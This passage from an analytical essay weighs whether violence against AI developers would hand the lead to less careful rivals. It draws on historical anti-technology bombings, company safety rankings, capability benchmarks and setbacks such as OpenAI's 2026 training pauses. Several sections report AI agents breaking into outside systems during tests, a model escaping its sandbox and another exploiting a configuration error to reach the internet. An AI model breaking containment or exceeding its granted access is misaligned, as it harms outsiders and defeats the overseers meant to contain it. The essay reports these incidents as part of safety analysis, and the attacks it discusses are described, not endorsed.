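If private attackers did turn to infrastructure, the argument from differential harm would be much weaker, because the damage would have no obvious tendency to fall on careful developers. A data centre may serve many customers, and its location depends on land, electricity and planning permission, which have little to do with how carefully a tenant tests its models. Chip plants supply careful and careless developers alike. Such an attack would still be a serious crime that endangered the people working at the site. The redundancy argument and the warnings about public reaction and government crackdowns would apply to it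 as much as to an attack on a person.

### Three earlier campaigns

In older campaigns against technology, we can ask whether the victims led the work that the attackers hated or were merely easy to reach. Between 1978 and 1995, Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs. He blamed industrial technology for destroying human freedom and attacked people who represented it to him, including computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives.

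In June 1993 Kaczynski badly injured two prominent researchers, the geneticist Charles Epstein and David Gelernter, a Yale computer scientist who had written a book about the computerised society to come. But none of the three people he killed was a researcher. They were the owner of a computer shop, a public relations executive and the head of a timber industry association, who was killed by a bomb addressed to his predecessor. The injured included students and a secretary. Lubrano notes that Kaczynski advocated "hit where it hurts", but killing the owner of a computer shop did nothing to hold back computing. Exposure and symbolism explain his choices much better than his strategic advice does.

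In 2011 a Mexican group called Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje ("individualists tending towards the wild") began attacking academics. It warned that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, might produce tiny machines that could copy themselves, escape human control and destroy life on Earth. Some present fears about AI are similar. In August that year a bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. The professors worked in computing and robotics, though they are often described as nanotechnologists. The group objected to the university's commitment to nanotechnology. It later claimed to have killed a biotechnology researcher at another Mexican university.

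Much of the world's leading nanotechnology research was in the United States, Europe and East Asia, but the group attacked people who represented advanced technology in its own country. This is probably the closest parallel to the first premise, because the group feared a worldwide catastrophe and targeted local academics who had little influence over whether it happened.

The third campaign was by the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmentalist network whose members burned the University of Washington's Center for Urban Horticulture in Seattle in May 2001. They were targeting the work of Toby Bradshaw, whom they accused of genetically engineering poplar trees. Bradshaw was a recognised expert on poplar genetics, so he was nearer the front of his field than most of Kaczynski's victims were to the front of theirs. However, he said he had produced his trees by ordinary cross-breeding,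 in which case the attackers had blamed him for work he wasn't doing.

The fire also destroyed research by Bradshaw's colleagues, some of whom were trying to save rare plants. The attack therefore harmed people who shared the attackers' concerns, much as the argument predicts for AI. But they were harmed because they worked in the same building as Bradshaw, and conservationists were no easier to reach than tree breeders. Safety researchers at an AI company are in a similar position because they often share offices with the people who make its models more capable. An attack on a company with a large safety team would therefore endanger more safety researchers than an attack on a company with hardly any.

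Three campaigns are too few to establish a rule, and some attackers have chosen the heads of important companies. In 2012 two Italian anarchists shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of the nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, in the leg. In 2017 the Mexican group claimed responsibility for a parcel bomb that injured the head of Codelco, Chile's state copper company. The attackers chose both men as representatives of a system they hated. The attack on Altman has more in common with these cases than with the killing of a shop owner. The older cases offer little direct evidence that attackers wanted a more important target but settled for an easier one, the behaviour that would best support the premise.

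## Whether the reachable developers are the careful ones

Premise 2 (the reachable developers are the careful ones) and premise 4 (the rivals who would gain are more dangerous) both require ranking developers by how careful they are. Several groups have published such rankings or run tests that supply part of one. Most put Anthropic first and OpenAI close behind, but they disagree about Google and Meta.

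### Rankings of companies

The newest broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from the companies' own documents, press reports, existing safety test results and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting whistleblowers. One of the experts was David Krueger, who wrote against violence after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The overall score is an average on the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0.

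Anthropic came first with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta was well behind at 1.32. xAI (United States), DeepSeek (China) and Mistral (France) failed. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether all the experts preferred Anthropic to OpenAI or one or two generous graders made the difference.

In a narrower comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve company safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The researchers work for SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, and took their criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, while the median company got 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on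 every point would still have scored only 54%. The Anthropic framework they scored dates from May 2025, before the company rewrote it and dropped its pledge to pause.

| Developer | Country | Index score, July 2026 | Index grade for existential safety | SaferAI's framework score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 (C+) | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 (C) | D+ | 33% |
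| Google DeepMind | United States (offices in London) | 2.01 (C) | D | 20% |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 (D+) | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 (D-) | F | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 (D-) | F | No framework |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 (F) | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 (F) | F | No framework |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 (F) | F | No framework |

SaferAI's researchers scored Meta a point above Google because they assessed only the commitments in the companies' frameworks. Meta's framework describes in some detail how a disaster might happen, while Google's leaves more to the company's discretion. The index also counts research and testing, where Google does much better than Meta.

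METR, a research group that tests AI models, lists twelve companies with published frameworks in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and none of them is Chinese. The Chinese companies Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax promised frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul but had not published them when SaferAI did its scoring. Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no such promise. The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own initiative. For the argument about who gains, though, a company that tests its models because the law requires it is as good as one that tests them willingly, provided the tests are equally thorough.

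### What the rankings miss

Both rankings rely mainly on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute says this makes it hard to tell a secretive company from a careless one, and that it cannot check whether official reports are true. It also cannot assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely publish that information. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use.

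xAI shows how far documents and conduct can diverge. As Stelling and colleagues point out, it promised in its framework to share test results, then released its model Grok 4 without the usual report. An earlier draft of the framework had contained specific limits on dangerous abilities. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability, and the final framework, which xAI published in August, no longer contained the limits. A score based only on the final text would miss this history.

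Some of the index's criteria also favour companies that cooperate with the institute or share its politics. Companies get credit for answering the questionnaire and for endorsing a statement against building superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Five of the nine companies answered the questionnaire. For the first time, xAI did not, and it fell to seventh place from fourth in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous December. Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Not answering may explain part of xAI's fall, but the institute also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Positions below the top three can change considerably in half a year.

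Mistral raised a different objection, saying that the index did not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which anyone can download and modify, as do three of the other low-scoring companies, all Chinese. The objection has some merit, because practices designed for a company that runs its own model may not fit one that gives its model away. But users can remove an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model, so some of the gap in scores probably reflects a real difference in risk.

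Neither ranking covers a secret state programme. A programme that published nothing would fail the index however careful it was, so little can be known about how it would compare with OpenAI or DeepSeek. The index also leaves out some companies near the frontier, including Moonshot AI.

### Tests on the models themselves

Another way to compare developers is to give many models the same dangerous requests and record how often each one helps. This avoids relying on companies' promises, but it measures only one kind of care, whether a company has trained its model to refuse people with bad intentions.

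Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports a test of 27 models using almost 2,500 requests drawn from real terrorist uses of AI. About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest. China's MiniMax came close behind them, which shows that a Chinese developer can do well. Two Mistral models ranked lowest, apart from two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. The organisation did not give each developer's score, and its summary doesn't mention Google or xAI, so the results can't show how the leading companies rank.

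A smaller test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, covered ten chatbots that teenagers might ask for help with violence. Eight gave such help, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Meta AI did so in 97% of its responses, dev.ua reported in March 2026, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI consistently refused. Snapchat is not a frontier developer, so its good result shows that a company can offer a well-behaved chatbot without doing much about the larger dangers of AI.

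Google did worse in tests of this kind than its place in the index suggests. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for things such as joining extremist groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never agreed on the most extreme topics, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any request. FAR.AI, the research group behind that study, later compared the safeguards of four American models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found Claude's and GPT's much stronger than Gemini's and Grok's.

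People who fear extinction mostly worry that a model will have aims nobody intended, which can happen even if it refuses to help every would-be terrorist. The index's grades for existential safety are more relevant to that fear, because they cover a company's plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans, its monitoring of models in internal use, and its research on the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google gets a D, and the other six companies get an F. So Anthropic loses its lead over OpenAI in the area that matters most to the argument, but the top three still score higher than the rest.

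### Matching care with reachability

Public prominence and country are crude measures of reachability, but they allow a rough test. When developers are grouped by country, reachability matches care fairly well. The five American companies in the index, counting Google DeepMind as American because its owner is, average 1.78, while the three Chinese companies average 0.74. Few people in America or Europe could name the head of Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, so the developers they think of first score higher on average.

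Whether the reachable developers are the careful ones depends on where the attacker lives. For an attacker in China, DeepSeek would be both famous and close, and it has a failing safety grade. The premise looks plausible when comparing countries largely because the known attack and the known threat against frontier developers both came from Americans. Mistral is another exception, since it is a Western company and has the lowest score of all.

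Within the United States, the match between reachable and careful developers is weak. The American scores run from 2.66 down to 0.65, almost as wide a range as the whole index. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are at least as famous as Altman, although mainly for other things, and their companies have the two lowest American scores. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are less widely known, and their companies rank first and third. If attackers chose among the five American companies at random, the one they hit would on average be as careful as the other four. Attacks would fall hardest on the careful American companies only if something steered attackers away from Meta and xAI, and fame doesn't obviously do that.

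It might be association with AI in particular, since OpenAI makes the best-known AI product and scores above the American average, but this evidence comes from only one company.

### Is OpenAI among the most careful?

The only known attack on a frontier developer hit OpenAI, which comes second in both rankings. The Future of Life Institute puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic in testing for dangers, because OpenAI runs a broader range of tests and works with a variety of outside testers. SaferAI's researchers rated OpenAI best at identifying and analysing risks, and its models did well at refusing harmful requests in both of FAR.AI's studies.

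However, OpenAI's overall grade had slipped from C+ to C since the previous edition. The institute wants the company to remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisory group, and to assess a new model's risks before staff use it widely, rather than afterwards. The institute also found that the company's conduct and position on legislation did not match its leaders' reassuring statements.

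On this evidence, OpenAI is one of the three most careful developers in the index, though it earned only a C. Its grade is almost a whole point above Meta's.

A separate question is whether the companies that gained from OpenAI's setback would be more dangerous. Seven of the eight others score lower than OpenAI's 2.28, and the eight average only 1.15. But Anthropic and Google, whose grades are closest to OpenAI's, average 2.34. If OpenAI's engineers and customers went mostly to those two, the industry might be about as careful as before. If they went to Meta and xAI, which average just under 1.0, it would be noticeably less careful. These comparisons assume that a grade point represents the same amount of safety everywhere on the scale, which nobody has shown. Even so, the same attack could either confirm or refute the argument, depending on which rivals were close enough in capability to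 benefit.

### The break-ins during tests in 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the experts who graded the index could not consider this because their evidence stopped in early June. Models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. OpenAI and these three developers have the four highest scores in the index.

The incidents are serious evidence against calling any of the four careful. A test is supposed to reveal what a dangerous model can do while it is still contained, but these tests harmed outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The failures are also more relevant to the fear of extinction than a chatbot's answers to a teenager are, because AI systems acted in ways their developers had not authorised. The institute's advice that OpenAI should assess the risks of internal use earlier looks better in hindsight.

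The incidents are harder to interpret as evidence of how the companies rank. A developer that rarely tests its models for hacking ability has few opportunities for an accident of this kind. xAI got a D- and DeepSeek an F in the index's risk assessment area, which covers such tests. Outsiders also hear about a break-in only if somebody notices it and discloses it. The absence of similar reports about xAI or the Chinese companies is therefore not good evidence of a clean record, because they may have run fewer tests, had less capable models, noticed less or disclosed less.

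A fair comparison would require knowing how many tests each company ran, with what precautions, how quickly it discovered a break-in and what it changed afterwards. Without that information, the incidents are a reason to think worse of all four companies, but not a good reason to reverse the ranking. They do narrow the gap between those companies and the rest somewhat, because a high grade for testing means less if the tests are not secure.

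### The objection that every developer is reckless

Some critics think it is misguided to sort AI developers into careful and reckless ones. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that "the more cautious companies today are still reckless." It objects that observers judge Anthropic by comparison with its competitors. In an ordinary industry, the essay argues, nobody would praise the restraint of a company that knowingly endangered billions of people.

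Their evidence is about conduct as well as outlook. They say that Anthropic changes its voluntary commitments at the last minute when it finds it can't meet them, and that its plans for handling very powerful AI are vague. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-level catastrophe from AI at 10% to 25%. Yet in testimony to Congress he compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes, useful machines that can kill people if designed or used badly. They find this comparison disingenuous, since no regulator would approve an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of destroying civilisation.

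The index's own graders called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate" and said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all weakened their promises to stop if their models became too dangerous. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the seven graders, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

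Other critics argue that the careful developers sped up the race. Anthropic's founders added another competitor at the frontier when they left OpenAI, and every competitor gives the others a reason to hurry. A careful company that wants to stay in front also has to build the dangerous models itself. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. Anthropic was careful and at first gave Mythos only to a small number of trusted organisations, but it had still shown its rivals what was possible.

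If this criticism is right, a company's grade overstates how much safer it makes the world. The grade covers what the company does with its own models and leaves out the pressure it puts on everybody else. Anthropic could deserve first place in the index and still have made the industry more dangerous. No ranking includes this effect, which would be very hard to measure because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved if Anthropic had never existed. MIRI wants the companies to beg world leaders to end the race, and does not argue for violence.

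### Why relative differences could still matter

The simplest reply to these critics is that the argument only compares developers, so it doesn't require any of them to be safe, or even decent. If OpenAI is reckless and xAI is more reckless, a transfer of the lead from OpenAI to xAI still makes things worse, even if OpenAI deserves no praise.

MIRI's essay even supports the argument on one point. MIRI says that cutting corners often helps a company compete, so a careless company won't necessarily be incompetent and waste any lead it gains. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and Boeing's managers played down a flaw in a flight control system that led to crashes killing 346 people, but both remain giants of their industries. xAI won a contract from the US Department of Defense in July 2025, around the time its chatbot was calling itself Hitler.

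The reply has no force for MIRI's authors, who don't think any team using present methods could build a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe.

Suppose that preventing disaster takes some unknown amount of care. If it takes more than even a careful developer provides, both careful and careless developers fail, and if it takes less than a careless one provides, both succeed. The extra risk from a careless leader is therefore the probability that the amount needed lies between what the two provide. Someone who puts that probability at 5% should expect replacing a careful leader with a careless one to add five percentage points to the risk, even if they believe that both companies will probably fail.

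Nobody knows how difficult the problem is, so it would be overconfident to put that probability at exactly zero. But the probability also depends on how far apart the developers are. For existential safety, OpenAI has a D+ and Meta and xAI each have an F, so the argument works only if the problem is too hard for a developer with an F but still easy enough for one with a D+.

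## Whether a setback for one company passes the lead to another

If a careful developer suffered a setback, the effect on safety would depend on which rival took its place. Since early 2024, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the lead, and they are the three companies with the best safety grades. A careless company could still benefit without taking the lead, for example by winning customers.

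### How the lead could pass

Staff might leave for a rival and take their knowledge of training methods with them. The effect would be large if many people left together and stayed in the industry, because the rival would gain a working team, but small if people stayed at the company out of loyalty or gave up AI work. Frightened staff would have no obvious reason to move to another famous company, since it could be attacked next. Those who did move might also care where they went, and an OpenAI researcher who worries about AI risk, for example, would presumably choose Anthropic over xAI.

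Customers can move faster than staff, because many use AI models over the internet and can switch supplier by changing some software. On Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Anthropic had 1,503 points in March 2026, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481 (Stanford HAI, 2026). On a scale like this, the 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that the higher-rated model wins about 53% of the votes, so most users would notice little difference between the four.

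Some customers could also switch to Chinese models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Z.ai, which makes GLM, has a D- for safety. If less careful companies gained from an attack, it would therefore most likely be by winning customers. But an attack on an executive or an office doesn't make a model worse or more expensive, so customers would have a reason to leave only if the service failed or the company seemed likely to collapse.

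Investors might also move their money to a rival if they thought one company was uniquely exposed to attack, but they would be more likely to ask all AI companies for better terms if they thought any of them could be next.

If a developer cancelled its chip orders or could no longer pay for its data centres, other companies could get the chips. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to *Our latest work*, a list of publications from the research institute Epoch AI, so other buyers would be waiting, and the richest would be best placed to get them. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If OpenAI had to give up chips, Anthropic would be an obvious buyer. Long contracts would slow the transfer, and an attack that left a company solvent would release no chips.

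The lead can also pass to another company even if no staff, money or chips move there. If the leading developer slows down for long enough to lose its advantage over the second, the second catches up by carrying on as before, and its distance from the third becomes the new lead.

### How far apart the developers are

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a capabilities index. GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models held first place in turn, each for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

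The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but OpenAI was often replacing its own model. In a list of record-setting models that Epoch AI published later, the lead passed from one company to another only nine times, and OpenAI held it for about 80% of the period. The median time a company stayed in first place was about 11 weeks, but OpenAI had three stays of roughly six to seven months.

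The table gives each developer's best score among models released by 2 August 2026. It converts the gaps between scores into time using Epoch AI's estimate that the top score rises 14 points a year. The last column repeats the overall grades from the July safety index.

| Developer | Best model | Score | Points behind the leader | Approximate time behind | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
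| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | Leader | C+ |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 3 weeks | C |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4 months | Not graded |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5 months | D- |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 7.9 | 7 months | C |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 154.4 | 8.1 | 7 months | F |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 8.2 | 7 months | D+ |
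| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 8.6 | 7 months | F |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 10.5 | 9 months | D- |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of two or three points, so the order of Google, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI means very little. Even first place is uncertain, because an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data put GPT-5.5 Pro slightly ahead of Fable 5. The index also leaves out many models that companies keep private, so the real gaps could be larger or smaller.

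Other rankings have the same top two companies but differ on who comes next. In July Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Fable 5 60 points, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 59 and Kimi K3 57. Anthropic's lead had shrunk from four points to one in about five weeks. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers, followed by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Google is one of the more careful developers, and its rank depends heavily on which index we use. By mid-November Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

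Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models between January and May 2026. It counts an open model as having caught up when the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the gap would be six months. The true gap may be larger still, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber tasks. Whatever happens to any one company, anyone can already get models less than a year behind the frontier.

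### What short leads imply

Suppose a setback delays Anthropic by three months when OpenAI is three weeks behind it. OpenAI takes the lead by a little over two months. But the industry reaches each new level of capability only three weeks later than it would have, because OpenAI gets there almost as soon. xAI is still more than six months behind the new leader.

When the lead is short, a setback can easily change who leads, but the change matters less. Someone who hoped to delay AI would gain three weeks at most, which is close to what the redundancy argument predicts. The new leader would be the company next in line, whose safety grade is only slightly lower. Meta or xAI could take first place only if Anthropic and OpenAI both lost more than half a year. Nothing in the record of attacks on AI developers suggests an effect that large.

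A change of leader may not matter for long. People who fear extinction care most about who is ahead when somebody builds a system that humans can't control. If that is years away, the lead will probably change several more times first, and a delay of a few weeks in 2026 will have little influence on who holds it then.

This reasoning would fail if leads began to compound. AI models now do part of the work of building their successors, so a developer with a better model might improve it faster and extend its lead. A small delay at the wrong moment could then decide which developer stays ahead. The record so far doesn't show this, since GPT-4's long lead disappeared and no model has led for nearly as long since. But GPT-4 did very little AI research, so its history may not be a good guide to what happens once models do most of it.

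### The attack of April 2026

The firebombing of Altman's home is the only direct evidence of how an attack affects a frontier developer's position, and it had no visible effect on OpenAI's. Thirteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which raised the top score on Epoch AI's index by about three points. OpenAI was already in first place and stayed there until Anthropic overtook it on 9 June.

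OpenAI must have done most of the work on that model before the attack, so the release can't rule out slower effects, such as trouble recruiting staff. Nobody was hurt and the company lost no important equipment, so we can't learn from this case how a developer would cope with a serious loss. The best available evidence on that comes from nonviolent setbacks.

### Altman's dismissal in 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him. He returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal.

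The episode shows how quickly a frontier developer's staff could move as a group. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use much of its technology, so it could have offered the employees something close to their old jobs. If they had gone, Microsoft would have gained most of OpenAI's technical strength in days.

In the end OpenAI's employees stayed, and no rival overtook the company at the time. GPT-4 remained at the top of Epoch AI's index for another three months, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it by a third of a point. Anthropic was not obviously less careful than OpenAI, and nothing suggests that five days of confusion at OpenAI explain Anthropic's success. It is also unclear whether Microsoft would have handled the research less carefully. Microsoft had more to lose from a scandal than a young company did, but it had no nonprofit board with the power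 to stop a project.

The crisis at OpenAI may have affected safety without changing which company led. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board. If they had been a real check on the company, OpenAI became less careful while keeping its lead. The argument from differential harm doesn't account for this kind of change because it covers only the companies' relative positions.

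The case would not easily apply to violence. The employees threatened to leave because they were angry with their own board, and they planned to follow their leader to another company. Many also owned shares that a collapse would have made worthless. After an attack by an outsider, the company would still exist, and its staff might well unite to defend it. The firebombing led to no similar threat to leave.

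### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment for running AI models. In September, OpenAI suspended training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the second pause lasted 11 days and covered both the training and internal use of the company's most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October.

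Anthropic also slowed down. At the end of August it said that it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September, soon after OpenAI's first pause. During the second pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. If anyone gained from the pauses, it was probably these two companies. Anthropic has a better safety grade than OpenAI, and Google has the same grade as OpenAI.

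But OpenAI didn't fall far behind. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and Artificial Analysis scored it four points above GPT-5.6 Sol and second only to Fable 5.1. OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, yet by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the two best models on Epoch AI's index. A pause in training mostly affects models months from release, so the full effect may not have appeared yet. Still, the company stopped work twice in two months and stayed in the top two, which is evidence that short interruptions don't set a leader back much.

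The pauses differ from an attack mainly in that OpenAI used the time to find and repair security weaknesses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. They said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

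OpenAI probably ended its September pause somewhat safer than it began it. A violent interruption of the same length would probably leave the company less safe, because it would spend the time dealing with guards, police interviews and frightened employees. Safety staff would lose as many working days as everyone else. OpenAI could also end its pause as soon as it feared losing ground, whereas a company under attack can't choose when to resume work. An involuntary pause would therefore set a company back at least as much as a voluntary one, which set OpenAI back only a little.

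### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In response, the government designated the company a supply chain risk, a label intended to keep military contractors from using its products. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and said the agreement included similar limits.

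In this dispute, a careful company lost a customer to a slightly less careful one. It is the clearest of these cases of the displacement that the argument predicts. But if OpenAI's limits are as strict as Anthropic's, the change may have made little difference to how the military uses AI.

Anthropic's overall position doesn't seem to have suffered. It took first place on Epoch AI's index in June, and by summer its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Growth in the rest of its business outweighed the loss of one customer, even one as large as the American military. We don't know how much faster it would have grown without the dispute.

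Anthropic lost the work because it insisted on a restriction that the customer disliked. It was penalized directly for its care, which is how Scott Alexander expected shame to work. A violent attacker does not select targets this way. The dispute therefore supports the claim that careful developers are sometimes penalized for being careful, but it provides little support for the claim that arson or shootings would follow the same pattern.

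### Whether followers depend on the leader

When one developer slows down, the others may slow down too, because followers learn from leaders. They read what leaders publish. They can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers of doing this with their models. A leader's successful product also shows followers that an approach works and is worth the money.

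If followers depended completely on the leader, a three-month delay for the leader would delay the whole field by three months, and the order of the companies would stay the same. The argument from differential harm is therefore weaker the more followers copy the leader.

The best evidence for dependence is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek produced R1, the first highly capable open model of this kind, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. Open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Many researchers had been experimenting with similar methods before September 2024, but OpenAI's success gave other developers a reason to spend heavily on them.

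Drawing on this history, one participant in an online discussion of Anthropic's strategy guessed that if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, human-level AI might arrive five to ten years later, because nobody else was pursuing it as effectively. Another thought that if Anthropic alone stopped, the others would hardly notice. Both guesses could be right, but the second is more relevant to attacks, because an attack of the kind on record affects one company. Stopping all three would take an agreement or a law.

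R1 can also be read as evidence against followers' dependence on the leader. OpenAI had hidden the full reasoning of its new models and published little about how it trained them, but this secrecy delayed competitors by only a few months. DeepSeek then publicly described its own method, so later followers could learn from another follower. In the summer of 2026, several Chinese companies were about as close to the frontier as Google and Meta, which suggests that much of the necessary knowledge is no longer exclusive to any one company.

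Epoch AI found that open models were three months behind the leaders on average from 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind in early 2026. A steady gap like this doesn't show whether a follower would take the lead if the leader suffered a setback. Followers would stay a fairly constant distance behind if they copied the leader, but also if they worked independently and bought the same improving chips a little later.

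A better test is whether rivals keep improving when the leader does not. The top score on Epoch AI's index hardly moved for almost a year after GPT-4's release, but OpenAI's rivals kept improving. Meta's best model rose from 110 points in February 2023 to 114 in July and 123 in April 2024, then passed GPT-4's 126 with 129 in July 2024. Anthropic went from 120 with Claude 2 to 127 with Claude 3 Opus in under eight months. A follower can evidently keep improving for a long time without a new, better model to imitate.

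That test has a weakness, since other companies could study GPT-4 throughout the year. They may have been catching up with a known target, and might have slowed down once they reached it. The first company to pass GPT-4 did so by a tiny margin, which fits this explanation. OpenAI retook the lead only six weeks later, so we never saw how far the others would have gone without OpenAI ahead of them.

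A follower can depend on the leading companies without depending on any one of them. OpenAI and Anthropic are so close together that a follower that learned from both could keep learning from one if the other suffered a setback. The setback might still delay the follower somewhat, especially if the two companies had different strengths, but by much less than it delayed the leader. Followers' dependence on leaders would have done more to preserve the order of the companies in 2023, when GPT-4 had no equal, than it does now.

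Companies behind the leader may also copy its safety practices. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and the other companies that have one published theirs later. Governments also pressed for these frameworks, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain why others adopted them. But if rivals take precautions partly because another company has taken them and still succeeded, a setback to that company could make the others less careful even if none of them overtook it.

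## Whether the lead would pass to governments or other countries

A setback at one American company would most likely benefit another, because the American leaders are close together. The international version of the argument is that China would benefit instead. Chinese developers have lower safety grades than the three American leaders, so a Chinese lead could be more dangerous. Whether an attack could give China the lead depends on how far behind its developers are and what the other American companies do in the meantime.

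### How far Chinese developers trail

Epoch AI measures the gap by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding how long ago the best American model was no better. From 2023 to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It was never less than four months and reached 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model at the frontier in those years came from the United States, and no third country was close. France's Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 in May 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI released o3, which scored 147.

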